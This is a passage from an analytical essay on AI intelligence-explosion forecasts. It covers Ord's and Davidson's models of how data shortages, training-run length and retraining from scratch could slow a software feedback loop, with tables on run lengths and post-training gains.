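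Ord thinks an explosion could go through several stages. Progress is exponential while people do the research, then faster than exponential while AI shortens each cycle of research and training. Once the cycles reach their minimum length, progress becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate, and eventually levels off. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, acceleration ends because improvements become too hard to find. In Ord's account, it can end earlier, while improvements are still plentiful, because the time needed to train the next system limits how short a cycle can be.

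Progress can still be very fast with a minimum generation time, but each new system has to be a bigger improvement. If a company could complete only four generations in a year, each would have to multiply effective compute by about 5.6 to fit three years of progress into that year, or by about 316 to fit ten.

Ord gives data a much smaller role, listing it as one of six possible ceilings on the process, alongside the limits of silicon chips and neural networks. The data that companies have or could acquire during an explosion lack a lot of information in many fields, especially knowledge that people cannot put into words or that depends on context. Even a very intelligent system could therefore be unable to learn certain skills.

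Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, and Ord also thinks performance may stop improving where no such check exists. If so, effective compute could grow without limit while the AI still fell short of people at some kinds of work. This is a problem for any forecast that converts effective compute into years of progress, as Davidson and Houlden's does. Ord's equations don't account for either of his points about data, so his theorem applies only where the next system's data is available on time.

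Ord also warns that measurements over a few months can neither confirm nor rule out a runaway, because a runaway depends on how generation times shrink over the whole process. He suggests governments could require leading companies to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

The table sets the models side by side.

| Model | Training data | Training time |
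|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy | No term for it | No term for it; Davidson widened his own forecast by eye |
| Eth and Davidson | The amount goes with computing power, the methods for getting good data go with software | A likely delay, outside the equation |
| Davidson and Houlden | Part of software, and about half or more of the room above human learning | Part of the starting speed; in a variant, training runs shorten with no minimum |
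| *AI 2027* takeoff supplement | Inside the estimates of how long people would take | Inside the same estimates |
| Ord | One possible ceiling, outside the equations | The central variable, with a probable minimum |

### Three ways to run short of data

Sceptics often object that data could not increase fast enough for such explosive progress. Davidson answered them in September 2026, in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He begins by separating three kinds of shortage, a scheme he credits to Herbie Bradley:

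- **Quantity.** The developer needs more data of a kind it already has, such as more Wikipedia articles, or more coding tasks as hard as the existing ones.
- **Quality.** The developer needs data that teaches the same skills at a higher standard. Examples are experts' step-by-step solutions to difficult maths problems, and the same data set with the poor material taken out.
- **Coverage.** The developer needs data on skills that its existing data does not show at all. A company might have thousands of finished financial models in Excel, for example, and no record of how anyone built them.

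A model that represents software with a single number does not separate the quantity, quality and coverage of data, which behave differently as AI improves. Davidson expects quality and coverage to slow the loop, because AI will surpass the examples human experts can give it and invent techniques no human has written about. He does not consider quantity a serious obstacle, although he accepts that limited data is already reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs.

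### Does the loop need more and more data?

Davidson argues that a feedback loop driven by software progress would not need a growing supply of data. The forecasts extrapolate past software progress, which he says "just is" getting the same capabilities from less compute and less data.

A company clearly needs no new data if it only wants to reproduce an existing model more cheaply, since it can reuse the old model's data. But an explosion requires better models, and whether those need more data depends on the kind of efficiency gain the company has found. If it has found a method that learns more from each word of text, it can train a better model on the same text, as Davidson assumes. If it has found a network that processes each word with less computation, the same chips can process more text or train a larger network, which needs more text to learn from.

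The rule of thumb that Davidson and Houlden use for the brain, about 20 tokens of text per weight, gives an estimate of how much more data training would need. The computation in a training run is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so if the two grow in step, each rises with the square root of effective compute. If all the gains came from more efficient processing, three years of progress, a thousandfold increase in effective compute, would require about 32 times as much data. Ten years of progress would require 100,000 times as much, which is more text than people could write in a year. The AI would have to generate nearly all of it or learn to use each example better.

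Past software progress has probably reduced both the computation and the data that training needs, but the measurements mostly cover computation. OpenAI's 44-fold gain in image recognition, for instance, counts only computation. Eth and Davidson cite one analysis that did measure data, which found that the amount of practice AI systems needed to reach a given score in Atari video games halved every 10 to 18 months. For large language models, which matter most here, Davidson says it is unclear how much sample efficiency in training has increased. His premise therefore has much less evidence behind it for data than for computation.

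He expects sample efficiency to improve greatly during an explosion. People learn from far less data than AI systems do, which proves that an efficient method exists, and the companies would have a strong incentive to look for one. But this is a prediction about what AI researchers will discover, and the trend in software progress that the forecasts extrapolate does not imply it.

Davidson also considers a possible objection: past software improvements came from an exponentially growing number of experiments, which may have needed exponentially more data as well as computing power. He answers that researchers can use the same data in every experiment. This is convincing for research on algorithms, since researchers can compare two training methods on the same text and reuse that text for the next comparison. It is less convincing for research on data, because researchers testing a new way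 of generating training tasks have to generate the tasks first. Davidson thinks it quite plausible that a large part of the measured progress in algorithms came from better data, so research on data may not be a small exception.

The most serious difficulty is that some algorithms work better in larger training runs, which is why Davidson and Houlden correct for fixed hardware. Davidson suggests that algorithms might improve half as fast if training compute stayed constant. That would halve r, and he says it "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". He classes the problem as a shortage of computing power, because it follows from the fixed stock of chips and would arise however much data the company had.

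The classification is reasonable, since extra data would not help a company that lacked the chips to train on it. But it supports only his claim about data. If the effect is as large as he suggests, the loop could still die out and progress would not accelerate, even if AI made its own data well.

When Eth and Davidson allowed for constant hardware, they halved their best guess for r, to between 0.5 and 2. Davidson and Houlden's 2025 correction, a factor of 9/16, was almost as large. A factor of a half would have made their median r about 1.05 instead of 1.2, so a somewhat different measurement could put it below 1.

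Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence on large and small training runs that suggests the effect is real. Eth and Davidson proposed studying whether major advances such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, depended on rapidly growing hardware. If they did, a company with a fixed stock of chips should expect fewer such discoveries, even with plenty of data.

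## How much does retraining from scratch slow the loop?

Even a company with all the data it needs has to train each new system before using it. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note shared that March for feedback, Davidson estimated how much this would slow the loop. His short argument about doublings implies that acceleration would take about 20% longer, while his two spreadsheets imply that an explosion would take two to three and a half times as long.

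### Paying for shorter training runs

In the argument about doublings, N is the number of times software must double before software progress becomes twice as fast. The returns to research, r, determine whether progress accelerates. If it does, a lower N means sharper acceleration. Davidson's rough median for N was 5, though he thought it could be as low as 2 or higher than 10.

Without retraining, the loop would have a single step, in which AI improves the software and so becomes better itself. Retraining adds a second step, in which the company trains a new system with the improved software. To double the overall pace, the company has to halve the time that both steps take.

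Davidson estimated that a typical training run takes about three months and that the gap between successive leading models is one to two years. Suppose a company spends 12 months on research and three on training. If AI makes the research ten times as fast and training time stays the same, the cycle shrinks from 15 months to 4.2, so progress is 3.6 times as fast. Even if research took no time, progress would be only five times as fast, because training would still take three months.

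The company can avoid this by using some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. When a training method becomes twice as efficient, a company normally uses the doubled effective compute to train a smarter model. It could instead train an equally smart model with half the computation, in half the time. If N is 5, the company therefore needs six doublings of software to double the overall pace. Five make the AI good enough to double the pace of research, and the sixth halves the training time. In general, the company needs N + 1 doublings instead of N.

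Retraining raises N, the number of software doublings needed to double the pace of progress, from 5 to 6, which is a small change. If growth is smooth, the time the model takes to reach infinity is proportional to N, so it rises by 20%. After ten doublings of software, a thousandfold gain, progress is 3.2 times as fast as at the start, compared with 4 times without retraining. In the most aggressive scenario Davidson considered, N is 1 and retraining raises it to 2, which doubles the time to infinity. After ten doublings, progress is then 32 times as fast as at the start, compared with about 1,000 times without retraining.

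Davidson concluded that retraining would not stop progress from accelerating if it would otherwise accelerate. This follows from his assumptions, because adding one to N reduces the acceleration without ending it.

Two of Davidson's assumptions are open to question. He treated research and training as sequential steps, although in practice researchers keep working while a model trains. He also assumed that a company can spread a training run across its chips well enough to finish in half the time. If it can't, he wrote, retraining could slow an explosion much more.

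The argument also depends on the company continuing to halve its training runs for as long as progress accelerates. In the simulation of August 2025, the median distance to the limits of software is 11 orders of magnitude, or about 37 doublings. If N stayed at 5, the company would have to halve its runs about six times, from 100 days to about a day and a half. If N stayed at 1, it would have to halve them about 18 times, to roughly half a minute. Both figures overstate the halving needed, because N would rise as improvements became harder to find. But training a leading model in anything close to half a minute is implausible, so the assumption of continued halving is likely to fail, and the sharpest explosions depend on it most.

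### Two spreadsheets

Davidson's spreadsheets start on the day full automation arrives. The company has just finished training its system, using 10^29 calculations over 100 days, and the chips from that run are now free. In one spreadsheet, the company uses half of them to search for better algorithms and half to continue training the AI. In the other, it uses all of them for research, and every new algorithm improves the AI immediately. Davidson thought the second version suited gains such as better prompting, better use of tools, and running a finished model with less precise numbers, and perhaps fine-tuning.

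He gave both spreadsheets the same starting pace. With the first day's research workforce held constant, software would take 35 days to double, about ten times as fast as progress when he wrote. The difference between the results should therefore come mainly from how long a new algorithm takes to reach the working model.

An example from the note shows why this takes so long. After 60 days, the company's training algorithms are four times as efficient, but the AI itself has improved much less. In those 60 days, half the chips have done only as much raw computation as 30 days of the original run. The algorithms have averaged about twice their starting efficiency over that time, so this computation adds 60% to the training the model already had.

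| Days after full automation | Total effective compute in training | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^29 | 1 |
| 60 | 1.6 × 10^29 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 2.5 × 10^29 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 13 |

The AI's research output rises in step with this total, so the feedback is weak at first and then strengthens. Davidson describes a gain of more than threefold after 100 days and a hundredfold after 200, but the figures in his table support only 2.5-fold and 13-fold.

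He then measured how long progress takes to reach infinity in each spreadsheet. Real progress would run into some limit before then, so the results are useful mainly for comparing cases. The table shows these times in months for several values of N, and includes a version in which the first training run lasts 30 days instead of 100.

| N | No retraining | Retraining, 100-day first run | Retraining, 30-day first run |
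|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

The explosion takes 3 to 3.5 times as long as it would without retraining if the first training run lasts 100 days, and 2 to 2.5 times as long if it lasts 30 days. The shorter run helps because the model starts with less accumulated training, so new training changes it sooner. In the 60-day example, half the chips would triple the accumulated training after a 30-day first run, instead of raising it by 60%.

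Davidson concluded that an explosion was unlikely to finish within ten months if training runs still took about three months when full automation arrived. It would become much more plausible if companies had already cut their runs to a month or less, or if they could greatly improve the AI without a new main training run. The times in the table would all be longer at his median N of 5, because every row assumes sharper acceleration than that.

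The two results tables in Davidson's note define N differently. The table for the 100-day run defines N as the number of times software must double before its pace doubles. The heading of the table for the 30-day run defines it as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles, which is the definition of r. Only the first definition fits the results. The no-retraining times are the same in both tables and rise with N, but they would fall if the columns showed r, because a higher r means a faster explosion.

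In Eth and Davidson's simple rule, each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last, so the pace doubles after r ÷ (r − 1) doublings. Returns of 1.3, 1.5, 2 and 3 give 4.3, 3, 2 and 1.5, which match the table's columns. Davidson probably chose those returns and converted them to N in both tables, but left the heading for r on one of them by mistake. A reader who trusted that heading would think returns of 4.3 lead to a slower explosion than returns of 1.5.

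Neither spreadsheet models retraining from scratch, despite the note's title. In the retraining version, the company keeps adding to the model it already has, so the original 100 days of training count towards every later system. Davidson mentions a version by Ege Erdil, a sceptic of a long explosion, in which each new model is trained from scratch, but doesn't report its results.

Davidson's figures give a rough idea of how much difference retraining from scratch could make. If the company started a fresh run on day 60, with half its chips and algorithms that were by then four times as efficient, the new model would have received about 2.8 × 10^29 of effective compute by day 200, compared with 1.3 × 10^30 for the model that never stopped training. A later start would give the fresh run better algorithms but less time to use them, and it would still end up far behind.

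### Why the two estimates differ

The N + 1 argument assumes that training runs get shorter as software progress gets faster. If a run takes three months at today's pace, it would take about nine days by the time progress is ten times as fast. The spreadsheets start at that faster pace but with a 100-day run, so the company begins with a long delay it has had no chance to shorten.

By the N + 1 argument, retraining would lengthen the explosion in the same cases from 8, 5, 3 and 1.3 months to about 10, 7, 4.5 and 2.2 months. These longer times are all less than half the spreadsheet's times for a 100-day training run. The spreadsheet's times for a 30-day run fall between the two, as expected if the starting length of the run explains the gap.

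Davidson therefore thought the choice between the estimates depended on how full automation arrives. If it came suddenly, companies would still be running the long training runs that suited slower progress, and the spreadsheets would give the better estimate. If AI took over research gradually, companies would have time to shorten their runs before full automation.

So far the change has been gradual. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a September 2026 paper by Alan Chan of the research organisation GovAI and more than 20 colleagues, Anthropic reported that its AI did 1% of the company's research and development work largely on its own in March 2026, and 26% in August. The N + 1 argument requires companies to choose shorter training runs as well as automate gradually, and current runs take three months or more, according to the same paper. A long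 run is often the cheapest way to get a better model, so companies may have little reason to shorten their runs until research is already moving much faster.

### Retraining in the August 2025 simulation

Forethought's simulation of August 2025, by Davidson and Houlden, includes a variant based on the N + 1 argument. Each time software doubles, the main version multiplies the doubling time by 2 raised to the power p(1/r − 1), where p measures the returns to parallel labour. If r is 2.5 and p is 0.3, the exponent is

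0.3 × (1 ÷ 2.5 − 1) = −0.18

Each doubling of software speeds up progress by 0.18 of a doubling, so the pace doubles after 1 ÷ 0.18, or about 5.6, doublings of software, which Davidson and Houlden round to 5. With retraining, the pace doubles after 6.6 doublings of software, and the exponent becomes −1 ÷ 6.6, or about −0.15. Each doubling then takes 90% as long as the one before, instead of 88%.

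They chose an r of 2.5 because they thought it was close to the median of the cases in which progress accelerates. In their range, that median is nearer 1.9, which makes N about 7. At their overall median r of 1.2, N is 20. Retraining therefore has even less effect in a typical run of the simulation than in their example.

The paper's derivation contains a sign error. When progress accelerates, the exponent p(1/r − 1) is negative, but Davidson and Houlden set it equal to 1/N and treat N as positive. Taken literally, their formula for this case would turn −0.18 into −0.22 and retraining would speed up the explosion. The final formula, which covers both acceleration and slowdown, avoids the problem by using the absolute value of the exponent:

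new exponent = x ÷ (1 + |x|), where x = p(1/r − 1)

This gives the correct −0.15. The printed version has λ where p should be, probably because the notation changed between drafts.

When r is below 1, the same formula makes progress slow down more gently. As research slows, the company has time for longer training runs, and a run twice as long on the same chips trains a model with twice as much computation, without any new discovery. The table shows how long each doubling of software takes compared with the one before, with p at 0.3.

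| Returns (r) | Without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 2.5 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 1.2 | 0.966 | 0.968 |
| 0.6 | 1.15 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 6.5 | 1.7 |

Adding retraining to the model makes only a small difference while progress is accelerating. Near the limits of software, where r is close to zero, it makes a large difference and speeds progress up. In the main version, doublings there become so slow that progress almost stops. In the variant, a doubling can never take more than twice as long as the last, which is hard to reconcile with a firm limit.

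This helps to explain an odd result. Adding an obstacle to the simulation left the odds unchanged or slightly higher:

| Progress | Without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years in 1 year | 56% | 57% |
| At least 10 years in 1 year | 17% | 19% |
| At least 3 years in 4 months | 41% | 41% |
| At least 10 years in 4 months | 12% | 14% |

To fit ten years of progress into one year, a run of the simulation has to cover ten orders of magnitude, and the limits are at most 16 away. The last part of the run is therefore usually close to the limits, where the variant helps most. Random variation probably also explains some of the difference. Elsewhere in the paper, Davidson and Houlden give 57% and 18% for the same version without retraining, one percentage point higher than in this comparison.

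The odds also barely move because they depend mainly on the initial speed-up, which the variant does not change. That speed-up already allows for training time. If training runs shorten in step with software progress from today onwards, a median speed-up of 8 means that a three-month run takes about 11 days when the simulation begins. Three years of progress in four months requires an average speed-up of about 18, which would shorten runs to about five days. The variant's 41% chance of this outcome therefore assumes that companies will already be able to train leading models in days. If runs still took three months, a company could complete only one in the four months.

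The method probably understates how much retraining slows the loop. Davidson and Houlden describe changing only the exponent, so the total apparently still includes the doublings that the company gave up to shorten its runs. If N is 5.6, those doublings make up about 15% of all software progress. This matters less in a typical run, where the share is nearer 5%.

Halving a training run may take more than one doubling of software. To halve a run without making the model worse, training efficiency has to double, which Davidson and Houlden count as two doublings of software. By their reckoning, then, N should become N + 2. For an N of 5.6, acceleration would take about 36% longer instead of 18%. That slowdown is still modest, and progress would still accelerate, but a scenario with an N of 1 would take three times as long.

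### If training runs stop getting shorter

In all of these calculations except the spreadsheets, companies can shorten their runs as much as they need to. Chan and colleagues consider the possibility that companies can't. They list time-consuming processes as one of four obstacles to an explosion, alongside diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, and tasks that are hard to automate. In their view, slow training runs could hold progress back even when each new system is a bigger improvement than the last.

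Whether a fixed training time limits the pace of progress depends on how much each system improves on the last. Ord works out the simplest cases. If each cycle adds the same amount to capability, progress eventually becomes linear. If each cycle multiplies capability by the same factor, the pace has a ceiling. If the factor itself keeps growing, progress keeps accelerating.

Eth and Davidson's simple rule can show when the factor grows. Suppose each round of the loop lasts three months, however good the AI becomes, and produces a system that contains everything the company has learned by the end of that round. Suppose also that the first AI workforce needs one round to double the total amount of research ever done. The table shows how many times better the software becomes in each round and over the first four rounds.

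| Returns (r) | Gain in rounds 1 to 5 | Total gain after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.6, 1.5, 1.4, 1.4, 1.3 | 5 |
| 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 16 |
| 1.2 | 2.3, 2.5, 2.8, 3.1, 3.6 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 2.8, 3.8, 5.7, 11, 30 | 660 |

The threshold is still r = 1, as in the models without training time. Above it, each three-month round produces more progress than the one before.

The delay still slows progress considerably. With returns (r) of 1.5 and no waiting, software would reach infinity after six months. With three-month rounds, software would be only about 11 times better by then. Even at an r of 1, three-month rounds reduce a year's gain from about 55-fold to 16-fold, because the AI researchers cannot use their own improvements until each round ends.

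The table also overstates progress. A company usually has to settle on a training method before a run begins, so whatever its researchers discover during the run has to wait for the next one. This adds another three months to the loop. With r at 1.5, progress would still accelerate, but the system that finished training at the end of the first year would be only about 14 times better than the one the company started with, instead of 660 times.

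In the bottom row of the table, software's doubling time falls from two months in the first round to under three weeks in the fifth, while each round still takes three months. This pattern might confuse someone watching such a company from outside. Ord argues that a shrinking doubling time is a sign of faster-than-exponential growth but doesn't show whether the loop itself is getting shorter. He adds that even a constant speed-up could be dangerous, because AI that made research ten times as fast would bring a decade of progress every year.

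Chan and colleagues calculate how progress could accelerate without any bottlenecks, including a fixed run length, which they do not model. They start from Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, which range from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging the estimates behind those figures, they find that each doubling of software would take about 76% as long as the last. The first would take 4.5 months, and after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as today.

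From the third doubling in that calculation, which begins after about eight months, software doubles in less time than a three-month training run takes. By the ninth, it doubles about every two weeks. If companies shortened their runs in step, then under the N + 1 argument the tenfold pace would arrive after about 23 months instead of about 17, and runs would have to shrink to about nine days. If runs still took three months, companies would have to fit six or more doublings into each new system to keep up.

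Improvements that large would be difficult to test. A full training run is the best check of whether new methods work at full scale, and a company with four runs a year gets four checks. To make each system 30 times better than the last, it would have to combine many changes that it had tried only in smaller experiments. Chan and colleagues find mixed evidence on how informative small experiments are. They may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers can already make some predictions from very small models, and AI might learn to make better predictions.

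Chan and colleagues also say there is no direct evidence of how far time-consuming processes could slow progress. Companies might avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run, or by training more efficiently, but it is unclear how much time either would save. They suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report how much training runs and experiments slow them down.

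## Can training runs be made shorter or avoided?

In Forethought's March 2025 note on retraining, Davidson assumed that a leading model takes about three months to train. That matched actual training runs at the time. Epoch AI's table of run lengths includes six language models that needed at least 10^25 calculations, and all six runs lasted between 89 and 104 days. Four of the six appear below, with three smaller models for comparison.

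| Model | Developer | Published | Length of run, in days | Calculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 15 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 64 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 95 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 100 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 89 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 90 | 3.5 × 10^26 |
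| EXAONE 4.0 | LG | July 2025 | 133 | 2.7 × 10^24 |

Training Grok 3 took 17 times as much computation as training GPT-4 but five fewer days, because xAI used more and faster chips. In a separate analysis of 38 leading language models, Epoch AI found that run lengths had grown by about 40% a year since 2020. At that rate, runs would have lengthened from GPT-4's 95 days to about 180 by the time of Grok 3. Most of the lengthening seems to have happened before GPT-4.

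Epoch's table stops in July 2025. The blogger alby13 (2026) reported in April 2026 that Elon Musk had said pretraining xAI's largest model, with 10 trillion weights, takes about two months. *Apertus* (2025) reports that training an open model with 70 billion weights took about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs. Three months is still a fair round number, though there is little public information about the largest runs of 2026.

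### What release dates can and cannot show

Post-training is much shorter than the main run, at least where developers have published both figures. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports about 47 days for the main run of an open model with 32 billion weights and 9 days for its post-training. The developers ran each stage of post-training several times to find good settings, because theory offers little guidance on which to choose. The 56-day total leaves out most of the research needed to develop the training recipe.

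Outsiders often have only the leading companies' release dates to go on, but frequent releases don't imply frequent main runs. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, a week after Anthropic's latest model, and Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) described releases as getting faster. Yet according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5*, OpenAI released no model with a fully retrained base, meaning the product of the main run, in the 14 months between GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5.5. If that trade-press account is right, GPT-5 and its successors before GPT-5.5 did not begin with a full new main run.

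Before GPT-5.5 was released, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the model, then codenamed Spud, was a new pretraining run that drew on perhaps two years of research. He said OpenAI would follow the run with reinforcement learning and then work on the model's behaviour. He expected the first release to be an early version, and OpenAI to do more of each step afterwards.

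A release date shows only that training ended before it. Companies train models side by side; alby13 wrote that xAI was training seven at once. They also hold finished models back for testing, as OpenAI did when it delayed software developers' access to GPT-5.5 for more safety work. They may not disclose whether a model had a new main run. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman would not say whether GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had one. He did say it was OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs.

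### Spending efficiency gains on speed

A company can shorten its training runs by using efficiency gains for speed, as in Davidson's N + 1 argument. Eth and Davidson give the example of a company with two-month runs whose training becomes 30 times as efficient. It could cut its runs to 20 days and still give the next model ten times as much effective compute. The threefold speedup uses up about a third of the efficiency improvement, measured in doublings.

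Training efficiency for language models has roughly tripled each year, but companies have not so far used these gains to shorten their leading runs, which have grown longer or stayed the same length. Epoch AI has estimated how long a run can get before it stops being worthwhile, and the reasoning behind that estimate also suggests when companies would start to choose shorter runs.

Suppose a company wants the best possible model by a certain date. An early start gives the run more time but commits the company to the algorithms and chips available that day. If algorithms and chips together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length T achieves effective compute in proportion to

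T × e^(−gT)

which is greatest when T = 1 ÷ g. Epoch's median estimates are that algorithms improve threefold a year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much computation for the same money each year. That makes g about 1.4 a year and the best length 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which is Epoch's own figure. Its range is 6 to 14 months.

If the stock of chips is fixed, only algorithms improve, and the best length for a training run rises to about 11 months. If algorithms then began to improve eight times as fast, which is Davidson and Houlden's median for software as a whole, the best length would drop to about six weeks. A three-month run becomes longer than the best length once algorithms improve about 3.6 times as fast as they do now.

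Eth and Davidson make the same argument without the numbers. They describe the length of a run as a compromise, and expect fast progress to push companies to finish early because a system would soon be out of date. The formula also gives some support to Davidson's assumption that runs shorten in step with progress, since the best length halves when the pace doubles. But the formula only gives the length a company would want. Whether the company could train a leading model in six weeks, or in one, depends on how well it can divide the work among its chips.

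### Using more chips at once

Training runs that use similar amounts of computation can differ greatly in length. In Epoch AI's table, ByteDance used 3.9 × 10^24 calculations in 21 days for a model it published in 2024, while the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi used almost the same number over 180 days for Falcon-180B. Epoch estimates, from rather vague company statements, that xAI's Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. That would take 102 days on 100,000 chips, or 51 days on 200,000, if the work divided perfectly among them.

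A training run never divides perfectly among chips because it proceeds in steps. At each step, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how every weight should change, and combine their results. The next step starts from the new weights, so it can't begin until the chips finish. Extra chips can make each step quicker, but the chips then spend more of their time exchanging results. Alternatively, they can process larger batches, so that the model needs fewer steps.

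Larger batches bring diminishing returns. A batch is a sample of the training data, and a larger sample gives a better estimate of how the weights should change. Once the estimate is good, more data at the same step adds little. A common approximation is

number of steps = M × (1 + K ÷ B)

where B is the size of the batch, M is the smallest number of steps that would ever be enough, and K is the "critical" batch size, which depends on the model and the task. A company training at the critical size needs 2M steps. If it quadruples its chips and its batch, it needs 1.25M steps, so the run is 1.6 times as fast but uses 2.5 times as much computation. Even unlimited chips would only make the run twice as fast.

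Runs on 100,000 GPUs suggest that leading developers still have room to use more chips. But as companies added chips, they also trained larger models, and their runs still took about three months. Their experience shows that very large models can keep that many chips busy, but not that the same model could be trained in a few days. This matters even if a company has a fixed stock of chips and shortens its runs through efficiency, because when each step takes less computation, each chip has less to do before it must exchange results again.

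### Starting from an existing model

A company can avoid some of the work by continuing to train a model it already has. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), on a model designed mainly for Indian languages, records the chip time for each stage:

| Stage | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Continued pretraining, including adaptation to longer texts | about 35,000 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | about 17,200 |
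| Reinforcement learning | 763 |
| Conversion to less precise numbers | 8 |

The total, about 53,000 GPU-hours, is under 1% of the 6 million used in the main run for *Apertus*. The comparison is rough because the models and chips differ, and because the count leaves out failed runs, tests, and the compute that earlier developers used for the original model.

Continuing to train an existing model preserves its design, including the number of weights and how they connect, and much of what it learned from its original training data. Switching to a better network design usually requires training from scratch. Eth and Davidson speculate that AI researchers might find ways to replace parts of an existing system, or even build AI by explicit design without any training.

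### Waiting for long tasks

Reinforcement learning has its own delay because the model has to attempt tasks before it can learn from them. At each step it produces several attempts, a program scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), a small study on four GPUs, reinforcement learning used more computing than any other part of the process because every step had to generate several samples for each prompt. *EngGPT2* (2026), also on a small model, found that chips ran at well below 10% of their capacity during post-training. It attributes this to generating answers one token at a time, frequent synchronisation between chips, interruptions for evaluations, and small batches.

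Long tasks make the delay worse. A model might finish a maths problem in a minute but need hours to write a large program. If the task is AI research, an attempt may include training a smaller model to test an idea. The reinforcement learning run for the Indian-language model ended at step 40. If each step had to wait a day for the model to finish its tasks, the run would take 40 days. More chips would allow more attempts at once but would not shorten any of them.

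Developers can spend less time waiting for long attempts by updating the weights with the finished ones while the rest continue. But the longer attempts then come from an outdated version of the model by the time they finish, and quick tasks dominate the early updates. Developers can also score parts of a task separately or make the model generate text faster. It is hard to tell how well these methods work on leading models, because the published measurements come from small ones.

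### Improving a model without retraining it

Other improvements need no main training run. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed five kinds of technique: tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. They measured each technique by its "compute-equivalent gain". If a model with the technique performs as well as one trained with five times as much computing power without it, the gain is 5.

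One example is verification. Researchers had a language model attempt 7,500 maths problems, then fine-tuned a copy to judge whether a solution was correct. When the original model faced a new problem, it wrote 100 solutions and submitted the one that the copy rated highest. A model with 6 billion weights that used verification did better than a model with 175 billion weights that had only ordinary fine-tuning. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much computation to train, so verification improved performance by more than a 26-fold increase in training computation did.

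| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, maths and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting to reason step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| Agent that plans, remembers and learns from mistakes | over 10 on a coding test | none | about 80 times |
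| Verification | over 26 on a maths test | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 in science, over 67 in maths | about 10% | unchanged |

Most of the techniques produced gains above 5, usually for less than 1% of the original training cost. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments themselves and had little confidence in individual figures. The gains were also often limited to particular tasks. For example, teaching a model to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 on that task but none on many other language tests.

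On a fixed stock of chips, the compute needed to run a system (last column) matters as much as the gain. If an agent needs 80 times as much compute to run, a company can run only an eightieth as many AI researchers. Davidson and Houlden count each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of software, so the agent's tenfold gain is worth about 6.6 doublings of the workforce. The extra compute takes away 6.3, leaving a net gain of about 0.3. For step-by-step prompting, the gain is worth 6.3 doublings and the extra compute takes away 3.3, leaving about 3. These estimates are rough because most of the gains are lower limits from a single kind of test.

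Developers have since turned step-by-step prompting into a form of training. Reasoning models learn, mostly through reinforcement learning, to work through a problem in writing before they answer. The first appeared in September 2024, and Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index then rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. At the rate Cunningham and colleagues use, 15 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, the extra 8 points a year are equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 3.4 each year. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor. Transformer attributed the industry's pause in scaling up pretraining partly to researchers finding more efficient ways to turn computing power into performance.

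Improvements after the main run are no longer always quick, however. In 2023, fine-tuning typically cost under 1% as much as the original training. Post-training took 16% of the days in the *Olmo 3* schedule, and Eth and Davidson noted in 2025 that fine-tuning was taking longer and becoming more important for new abilities.

Better software around the model also helps. Brockman told Kantrowitz that progress was "no longer just about the model" but also about the harness, or scaffolding. A harness can let the model keep notes. This is a partial substitute for continual learning, in which a model would keep adjusting its weights as it worked instead of waiting for the next run to learn something new. In the Stratechery interview, Brockman said that written notes had gone surprisingly far and that whether memory ends up in the weights is a detail. The difference may matter more for AI research,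 because notes can record the result of an experiment, but it's less clear that they can give a model better judgement about which experiment to run next.

Making an existing model cheaper to run requires the least training. Converting the Indian-language model to less precise numbers took 8 of the 53,000 GPU-hours. Eth and Davidson cite an informal analysis which found that the amount of text a dollar buys, at equal performance, had doubled about every 3.6 months since late 2021. That figure also reflects cheaper hardware, lower profit margins, and newly trained small models, which need a main run. Developers can reduce the precision of a model's numbers only a few times before its answers get worse.

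### Do these gains run out on a fixed base model?

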